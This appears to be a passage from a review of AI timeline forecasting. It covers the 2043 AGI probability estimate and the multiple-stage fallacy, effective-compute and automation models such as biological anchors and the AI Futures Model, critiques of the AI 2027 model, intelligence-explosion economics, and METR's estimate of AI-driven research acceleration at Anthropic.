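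*Measuring Technological Convergence in Encryption Technologies with Proximity Indices* (2024) measures convergence using citations between scientific papers. Each paper has a score for how strongly it belongs to a technology. When a paper on one technology cites a paper on another, the index adds the average of their two scores, so a paper scoring 0.8 that cites one scoring 0.6 adds 0.7. The monthly total measures citations from the first technology to the second, and a second index measures citations in the other direction. The total can rise simply because researchers are publishing more papers.

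These measures describe existing connections. To validate one for forecasting, researchers would have to hindcast with it, as Farmer and Lafond did with cost trends, and check whether fields with rising scores later produced more joint inventions than other fields. Such tests of convergence measures are hard to find. Until there are some, a rising score is a reason to look more closely at two fields, but not a basis for a probability or a date.

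### The 2043 estimate

The best-known dispute over combining probabilities in AI forecasting concerns *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). The essay estimates the chance that, by 2043, AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less (set at $25 an hour) and will be deployed at scale. It was entered in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%.

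They divided the outcome into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. They then did the same for 2100.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| Find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| Cut running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 90% |
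| Build enough chips and power plants | 46% | 99% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| Avoid delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Avoid derailment by economic depression | 95% | 98% |
| **All steps** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

This target is much harder to meet than most definitions of AGI. AI that could do every job but cost $100 an hour would not count, nor would AI that could do only office work. The 0.4% estimate is therefore compatible with a high chance of AGI under a weaker definition, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected "stunning advancements" within the same twenty years.

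### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics call this kind of argument the multiple-stage fallacy, a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They object to the probabilities that people tend to put in. The multiplication is sound, because the probability that several events all happen always equals the probability of the first times the probability of each later event given the ones before it.

If ten steps are independent and each has a 70% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Other assumptions give very different results, even if each step, or each way of achieving it, still has a 70% chance on its own.

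| Assumption | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| The steps are independent | 2.8% |
| The steps share a cause: an even chance of 95% each or 45% each | 30% |
| Each step has a second, independent way to succeed, also at 70% | 39% |
| The steps all succeed or all fail together | 70% |

In the shared-cause case, each success is evidence that conditions are favourable, so a forecaster should give the first step 70%, the second 79% and the tenth 95%. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), lists failing to make this adjustment as the first and most important problem. People estimate a late step from what they believe today, when they should imagine that every earlier step has already succeeded.

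Yudkowsky's example is Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination. The statistician Nate Silver named six obstacles and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, or about a 2% chance of passing all six. By late March 2016 two obstacles remained, so this reasoning implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that the market price implied roughly an 80% chance of passing one obstacle and 90% of passing the other, which would have sounded overconfident to many people. Anyone who refuses to give such high probabilities can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

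The post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that the reverse error is also possible. If someone lists ten independent routes to an outcome and gives each a modest 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If the true figure for each route is 3%, that chance is actually 26%.

### The reply, and the evidence since 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the criticism and discussed Silver's mistake. They argued that their steps cover alternative routes because the steps don't depend on any particular algorithm. Their one firm technical assumption was that AI in 2043 would still run on semiconductor chips. They also said that their probabilities were conditional. For instance, they assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but would also face a higher risk of war and regulation.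 They cited the 41% estimate for 2100 to show that the method doesn't always produce a tiny number.

The figure for 2100 does show that, but we can't use it to judge whether the probabilities for 2043 are right. Those depend on the evidence for each step, and some of that evidence has changed.

They based their estimate for the algorithm step on slow progress in robot walking, driving, radiology and the simulation of a worm's nervous system. In driving, 27 of the 31 predictions they collected had already proved too optimistic. For the learning step, they argued that people need 20 to 30 years of sequential practice to master complex work, and that AI would need a much faster way to learn. METR's time horizon had grown to about three hours at 80% success by May 2026, without any system spending decades practising. This should raise the probabilities of both steps, at least for work on a computer.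 It is weaker evidence for physical jobs or for tasks that need judgement.

Setting both of these steps to 100% raises the total only to 1.7%. Setting the cost step to 100% as well raises it to 10.4%, so the disagreement depends heavily on the 16% for cost. That number comes mostly from a guess about how much computation AGI will need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and spread their probability for AGI's needs evenly over a range from far below this to far above it. They gave only a 10% chance that AGI needs 10¹⁶ operations a second or fewer, in which case their hardware forecasts make the cost step about 98% likely. The most useful new evidence would therefore be the cost of running AI systems that can do a whole job.

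Faster progress would also affect the last five steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, would probably come in the final few years, which leaves a long time for a war or a pandemic to interfere. They advised readers who expect it within five or ten years to lower their estimates of these risks substantially. Together, the five steps have a 38% chance of success, and halving each risk raises that to 64%. The same evidence can therefore justify raising several of the ten probabilities at once, and someone who updates only the algorithm step will get an overall probability that is too low.

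## Models that combine compute, algorithms and investment

Models of AI progress use equations to describe how some of their inputs affect one another. Most measure progress in effective compute, so they need estimates of how fast it grows and how much is enough.

### Effective compute

The computation used to train a model equals the money spent on it times the number of operations that a dollar buys. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, which has the same effect as buying more of them. Effective compute is therefore

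E(t) = M(t) × D(t) × S(t)

where M is spending on training, D is operations per dollar, and S is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 at the start. Because the three quantities multiply, their yearly growth factors do too. If spending doubles, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and new algorithms need only a third as many, effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4. The time needed to reach a target is

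years = log(target ÷ current level) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Estimates of the growth factor have risen a lot. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the 3.6 that two early models assumed with 10.7 from Epoch AI's later data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 2.6 for computation and 5 for algorithms, for a combined factor of 13.

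Suppose a milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, a figure chosen only for illustration. The table shows how long it would take to reach, first without a slowdown and then if growth in computation slows to 1.3 times a year while algorithms keep improving at the same rate.

| Source of estimates | Computation, yearly | Algorithms, yearly | Effective compute, yearly | Years to 10,000 times | Years if computation slows |
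|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two early models | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 17.6 |
| Epoch AI, from Astral Codex Ten | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| METR | 2.6 | 5.0 | 13 | 3.6 | 4.9 |

Epoch AI's and METR's estimates give nearly the same date until computation slows. They then differ by about two years, because METR attributes a larger share of the growth to algorithms. That share is hard to check. Researchers can count chips and dollars, but METR describes estimates of algorithmic progress as still highly uncertain.

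Faster growth also makes the forecast date less sensitive to errors in the target. A tenfold error in the target moves the date by 22 months at the slowest rate in the table and by 11 months at the fastest.

### A target taken from the brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors was the most influential early model of this kind. It forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra made several estimates of the computation needed to train such a system, most of them based on the human brain. They differed in the length of task the system would have to learn, from seconds to years, and one extreme estimate counted all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. She weighted these estimates, projected trends in spending, prices and algorithms, and estimated when effective compute would be sufficient, with a median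 date of 2050.

Whether the brain is a sensible guide mattered less here than many critics expected. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the most plausible estimate barely changes the forecast date, since the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out. The gap was about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years to cross at growth of 3.6 times a year, but under 12 years at 10.7 times a year.

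Most of the difference between those rates comes from algorithms. Cotra's main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, or improved 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 1.3 times a year, because researchers could not directly optimise a system that nobody had yet trained. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

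Her range of dates was too narrow for an error this large. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast in 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research had criticised the model for using single values instead of distributions for important growth rates. A very wide range for the target does not make up for leaving out uncertainty in the growth rates.

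### Adding automation and investment

Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) kept Cotra's way of setting the target and added the automation of research. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of them than to do 20% of them. As effective compute rises through this gap, AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, and effective compute rises faster still, with the change being abrupt if the gap is narrow.

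With Davidson's own settings, the model gave AGI in 2040 according to the AI Futures Project, or 2043 according to Astral Codex Ten, which says that adding automation shifted the date by ten years. In 2025 John Crox reran the model with Epoch AI's growth rates and got 2030. Correcting the inputs therefore moved the date at least as much as adding automation had.

GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, also models the rest of the economy. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research, so investment depends partly on AI progress. Cotra's model used a fixed projection of investment instead. With its median settings, GATE gives a date of 2034 for AGI.

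### Inputs that slow down together

Davidson's model and most of its successors include a rule for how research turns into better algorithms. METR uses a simple version in a model with eight parameters:

S′(t) = R(t) × S(t)^(1−β)

The growth rate of efficiency is S′/S = R/S^β, where S is efficiency, S′ is the rate at which it improves, R is the amount of research, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If research stays constant, growth slows as S rises, so a steady growth rate requires ever more research.

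Research depends on human labour L and computation C:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

Here *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Once AI does half of them, people can concentrate on the other half, so their labour counts double. At 99% it counts a hundredfold. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computation contribute. Finally, the automated share depends on effective compute:

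f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E_half))

E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, σ is the S-shaped function used for benchmark scores, and *v* sets how quickly AI takes over more tasks as it becomes more capable. Under METR's range for *v*, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. Going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 to 7.5 years if effective compute grew at a steady 13 times a year. In the simulations, where the growth rate changes, the median date for 99% automation is in 2032. That date depends most on *v* and β.

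These equations also show what is wrong with the table's last column. Growth in efficiency stays steady only if R grows β times as fast as S. Without further automation, the long-run rate is therefore

growth of S = (α × growth of L + ζ × growth of C) / β

where each growth rate is the logarithm of a yearly growth factor. Researchers need computers to run experiments, so when computation grows more slowly, algorithms eventually improve more slowly too.

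With the midpoints of METR's ranges (α = 0.21, ζ = 0.69 and β = 0.65) and no further automation, effective compute reaches 10,000 times today's level in four years if computation keeps growing 2.6 times a year. If computation grows only 1.3 times a year, the equations give almost ten years, even if companies could double their research staff every year. That is a delay of nearly six years, whereas treating algorithmic progress as independent of computation gave a delay of little more than a year. Automation would shorten both timelines, but computation and algorithmic progress would still be linked.

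Investment is also linked to compute and algorithms. Companies pay for computers out of revenue, or with money from investors who expect revenue later. If customers spent less than expected, companies would buy fewer chips and run fewer experiments, so algorithms would improve more slowly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in both training computation and human labour to slow.

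These links also change the probabilities. Suppose computation and algorithms each have a 20% chance of slowing sharply. The chance that both do is 4% if they are independent, but up to 20% if they share a cause. The same is true of unexpectedly fast growth, so a model that samples its inputs independently gives too little probability to very early and very late dates.

METR draws its parameters independently and uses one fixed path for computation, which grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and then gradually slows, so no simulation includes a collapse in investment. METR expects any reasonable model to forecast superhuman AI researchers by the end of 2035, unless progress stalls or people choose to slow it down. Those exceptions cover a large part of what a forecaster would want the model to estimate.

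### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent, and a timelines model with two versions. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning roughly an AI that gives a company 30 copies of each of its programmers, all as good as the best of them and working 30 times faster.

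The simpler version extended the trend in METR's time horizon until it reached the level each forecaster considered sufficient. The forecasters gave about a 40% probability to exponential growth and another 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They then shortened the resulting timeline to allow for AI's help with research.

The most detailed criticism came in 2025 from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Much of it concerned the shape of the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then *n* doublings take

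T × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

This never exceeds T/α, however large *n* is. With the model's values of 4.5 months and 0.1, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting level. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median only moved to 2035. Although α had so much influence, the forecasters gave it a single value with no uncertainty.

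The model also fitted past data poorly. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI's help, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. METR's series had just 11 data points, and titotal found two three-parameter curves that fitted them about equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

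The forecasters preferred the more complicated version, whose description included a curve fitted to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. But instead of that curve, the code used the forecasters' own guesses for when AI would match the best human score.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique before publication and accepted several points. He agreed to remove one argument for the superexponential curve and agreed that a widely shared graph of the time-horizon trend did not represent the model's output. He also released a revised version with a range for α and a median of 2030. He disagreed with titotal about methodology more generally.

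The main theoretical argument for the superexponential curve is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so its time horizon must at some point become infinite. This is a reason to expect growth to accelerate eventually, but it does not support the figure of 10% or a date in this decade.

The scenario's date did not come from the model. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the team produced the timelines forecast late in the project, and that moving the story to another year would have taken a lot of work. The forecast was mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. Errors in it therefore don't show that 2027 is wrong, but the simulations also add little support for that date. FutureSearch, which contributed to the forecasts, expected these developments much later because real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years.

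titotal did this work in spare time. Sarma and colleagues recommend permanent institutions to test influential AI forecasting models, with scrutiny comparable to what climate and macroeconomic models receive.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters by METR's count. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, will arrive. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that such a system would need, and the model converts it into the effective compute required. The model then simulates how compute grows and algorithms improve until effective compute reaches that level.

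In this model, research equals "research taste", which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, times the rate at which a company can carry them out. That rate is

X = (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is computation for experiments and L is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns, and *a* sets their relative importance. The median estimate of ρ is slightly below zero, at about −0.15. With a negative ρ, a company with unlimited programmers could still run only a limited number of experiments, because it would run short of computers. METR's simpler formula has no such limit.

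The new model gave much later dates. With median parameters and the superexponential curve, the old model had forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one forecast December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed the five years to these changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Revised parameters, mainly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
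| Slower growth in computation and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computation as well as labour | 1 year |

The two-year change came from correcting a programming error and an assumption the team had not noticed, that algorithmic progress does not get harder. By running the model backward, titotal had found a problem in the same part of it. At least three of the five years came from mistakes or omissions in how the inputs were linked, or from slower growth in the inputs, and less came from new evidence about AI.

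The model still used a superexponential curve, and its forecasts were still sensitive to that choice. With Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, replacing the curve with an exponential one delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. According to METR, changing the parameter that controls the acceleration could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

Both forecasters used their own judgement to adjust the model's output. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 because the model might contain unknown mistakes and left out possible shortages of training data. He had similarly adjusted the old model's output, from December 2028 to 2030. His new 10th percentile was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085.

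### Labour uplift and revenue as alternatives to the time horizon

The August 2026 version added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The authors' favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the excess over 1:

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

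Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Reaching the required uplift would take 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The required uplift matters less than the required time horizon did. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. The current uplift is harder to estimate. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, which Lifland and colleagues think is probably an overestimate. Raising the current uplift from 1.2 to 4 moves the forecast from May 2029 to September 2027.

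The revenue method assumes that a company's revenue grows exponentially with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, according to the AI Futures Project. The forecaster guesses how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder and finds the matching score. The model then converts scores to effective compute, assuming that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. Revenue can also change for reasons unrelated to capability, such as a company using more of its chips to serve customers.

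All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the methods share the same projections for computation and labour, and the same forecasters chose their parameters. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift parameters. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent models would be.

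The model still leaves a lot to judgement. The August forecasts for the Automated Coder, after each author's adjustments, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

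Evidence from November 2026 suggests that these distributions were too narrow in at least one respect. Lifland and colleagues calculated from a METR report that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

Other evidence from the same month raised doubts about the time horizon as an input. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio were constant, forecasters could largely correct for it by setting the required horizon on the benchmark's scale. But Naam found that the gap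 was widening. If that continues, a doubling time measured on benchmarks will be too short for real work, and the time-horizon method will give dates that are too early.

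## The feedback from AI to AI research

AI systems now do part of the work of building better AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI did 26% of the research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. They use "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less. Whether the feedback leads to one depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much computation researchers need to test them.

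### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Economists describe research with a production equation. With S for algorithmic efficiency, the version that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI is

S′ = θ × S^φ × F(C, L)^λ

S′ is the rate at which efficiency improves and θ is a constant. F combines computation for experiments, C, and research labour, L, into a single amount of research. λ is 1 if twice as much research gives twice the progress, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. φ determines how past progress affects the next improvement. Dividing by S gives the growth rate:

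S′/S = θ × F(C, L)^λ / S^β, where β = 1 − φ

If β is positive, ideas get harder to find as software improves, as in METR's eight-parameter model.

Now suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the number of chips is fixed. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to S. If experiments needed no computation, F would also grow in proportion to S, and

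growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as r = λ/β, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, r is 1.4, and after ten doublings of efficiency, growth is four times as fast as at the start. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8, and after ten doublings growth is half as fast. Software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

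Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimates use limited historical data, from a time when people did nearly all the research.

### What a compute bottleneck does

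Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. The effect of a computer shortage depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra labour can make up for missing computation. If σ is above 1, the condition for acceleration is still λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, the condition becomes (labour's share of research) × λ > β. If labour and computation have equal shares, r would have to exceed 2, which is above all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

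If σ is below 1, a fixed number of chips limits how much research can be done, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if ideas got easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

But the ceiling may be very high. This table shows how much research increases when labour grows and computation doesn't, if the two start with equal weight.

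| σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the research | 2 times |
| 0.87 | 2.9 times | About 100 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |

The middle row corresponds to the AI Futures Model's median estimate of ρ for coding labour. A bottleneck of that strength would hardly matter at first, but a bottleneck with σ = 0.5 would stop the feedback almost immediately.

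Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily computation and researchers can replace each other, at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They first looked at how much more computation per employee the companies used when it became cheaper relative to wages. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes. However, experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, so they also estimated σ using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. The result was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

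These estimates use only 27 yearly observations. They also assume that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training, which fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in the data. The second estimate depends on that number, so it could be badly wrong.

Some delays have little to do with the number of chips. Large training runs can take three months or more, and a company whose researchers think ten times faster still has to wait for the run to finish. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this wait slows progress. One way to avoid it is to keep improving a model after its main training run.

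### Before research is fully automated

The condition on r assumes that AI can already do all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the earlier period, when AI can do some research tasks and people do the rest. AI can improve by learning to do more of the tasks, or by doing more work per chip on those it can already do.

An explosion requires a return above 1 on both capability and efficiency, because the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research if AI only becomes more efficient, and the same chips have to cover more and more work if it only learns new tasks. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, using METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency.

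In simulations that sample from this uncertainty, an explosion occurs 49% of the time. The share is 0% among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better would do more to settle whether an explosion will occur than measuring all the other inputs. The simulations don't include any shortage of computation for experiments or training, which would lower the 49% figure.

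### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of the information about AI's effect on AI research had come from the companies themselves. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the researchers, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

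METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true ratio were close to 1.3 or 3.

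Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make its recent progress look too fast. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own trend could be the better guide.

The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that such a jump could have an ordinary cause: chance, a company catching up after falling behind, or an unusually large increase in training computation, which a company cannot keep repeating. METR is confident that faster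 growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration it measured.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.7. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

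Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided computation between capabilities and safety. If Anthropic had moved computation towards capabilities, progress could have sped up without any help from AI.

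### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute grows at the rate c + s, where c and s are the logarithmic growth rates of training computation and algorithmic efficiency. If c stays the same and the total doubles, the new rate of software growth must satisfy

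c + s_new = 2(c + s), so s_new/s = 2 + c/s

With METR's earlier yearly factors of 2.6 for computation and 5 for algorithms, c/s is 0.59 and software has to improve 2.6 times as fast. With Epoch AI's factors of 3.6 and 3, it has to improve 3.2 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Software progress depends on both labour (L) and computation for experiments (C). If the two matter equally, software growth is proportional to L^½ × C^½. Making software improve *x* times as fast with the same computation then requires *x*² times as much labour, so Cotra's range of 2 to 3 becomes a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Since faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises the current figure to about 10. An uplift of 10 means that each researcher works ten times as fast, which is worth more than having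 ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on labour's exponent. Cotra uses 0.5, while the midpoint in METR's eight-parameter model is 0.21. The table shows the labour uplift needed at the start of an acceleration, using METR's growth factors.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Software speed-up | Labour uplift, exponent 0.5 | Labour uplift, exponent 0.21 |
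|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.6 | 7 | 94 |
| 1.7 | 2.1 | 4 | 35 |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |

The bottom row is roughly what the all-developer estimate would imply if AI caused 80% of it. An uplift of 12 would make overall progress 2.5 times as fast with Cotra's exponent and 1.4 times as fast with the lower one. The staff's figure is therefore compatible with either of METR's estimates, depending on the exponent, which nobody has measured well.

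The correction for ideas getting harder to find is just as uncertain. With METR's midpoint of 0.65 for β and Cotra's equal weights, sustaining a doubled pace for six months would multiply the required uplift by about five, from 7 to more than 30. Cotra's figure of 10 therefore implies either that the full speed-up is very recent or that the difficulty of finding ideas rises more slowly than METR's midpoint suggests. She says the figure could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

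Cotra also assumes that the computation used for experiments grew at its usual rate. If Anthropic had twice as much as the trend implied, the required uplift would be half as large. METR's confidence about computation applies to training, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic also had more for experiments.

Direct evidence on labour uplift is weak. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing its sample size, its framing and earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately. Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026) used a similar figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code was as good as the old and no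 wordier. Others at METR disagree. Earlier in the year, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI at only about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 in January.

### How the AI Futures Model failed

METR's estimate surprised the forecasters whose model describes this feedback in most detail. Kokotajlo's August version of the AI Futures Model gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, but even that version put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up below 4%.

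Lifland and colleagues then updated the forecast by filtering the model's simulated futures, each of which has its own random draw of parameters. They did not change the parameter distributions, but kept only the futures that matched an AI speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. Among these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because in most of the futures first selected, the speed-up had been growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months.

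They also tried simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, matching November only | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| AI's effect on software research per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Levels of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if a software-only explosion happens | During 2027 |
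| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The research-taste method assumes that the recent pace continues without further acceleration, so someone who expects a compute bottleneck to stop the feedback could still accept a date in 2027. To reject that date, they would have to doubt that the recent pace is real, that it will last, or that the method sets the right target. Most of the methods use data from Anthropic, so an error in those data would shift several of the dates together.

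Filtering is a sound way to update a model that is basically correct, but a surprise this large is also evidence that the model is flawed. Suppose someone had thought there was a 10% chance that the model lacked something important, and that such a flaw would make a speed-up of 1.7 or more 50% likely. After seeing the speed-up, they should raise their estimate of the chance of a flaw to 58%, which means the filtered futures would probably come from the wrong model.

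The estimate of 1.7 is uncertain. A forecaster who trusted the model's original probabilities should conclude that the true speed-up is probably somewhat lower, because those probabilities strongly favoured small speed-ups. Selecting futures that match 1.7 leaves out this correction.

In the median filtered future, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with METR's other results from the same autumn. AI could not contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful.

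Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the model's parameters and structure, but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. One of their leading explanations was that the August model may have underestimated how much AI already helps when it codes almost as well as the model's Automated Coder. They also inferred that AI's contribution to software research must recently have been growing by a larger factor with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

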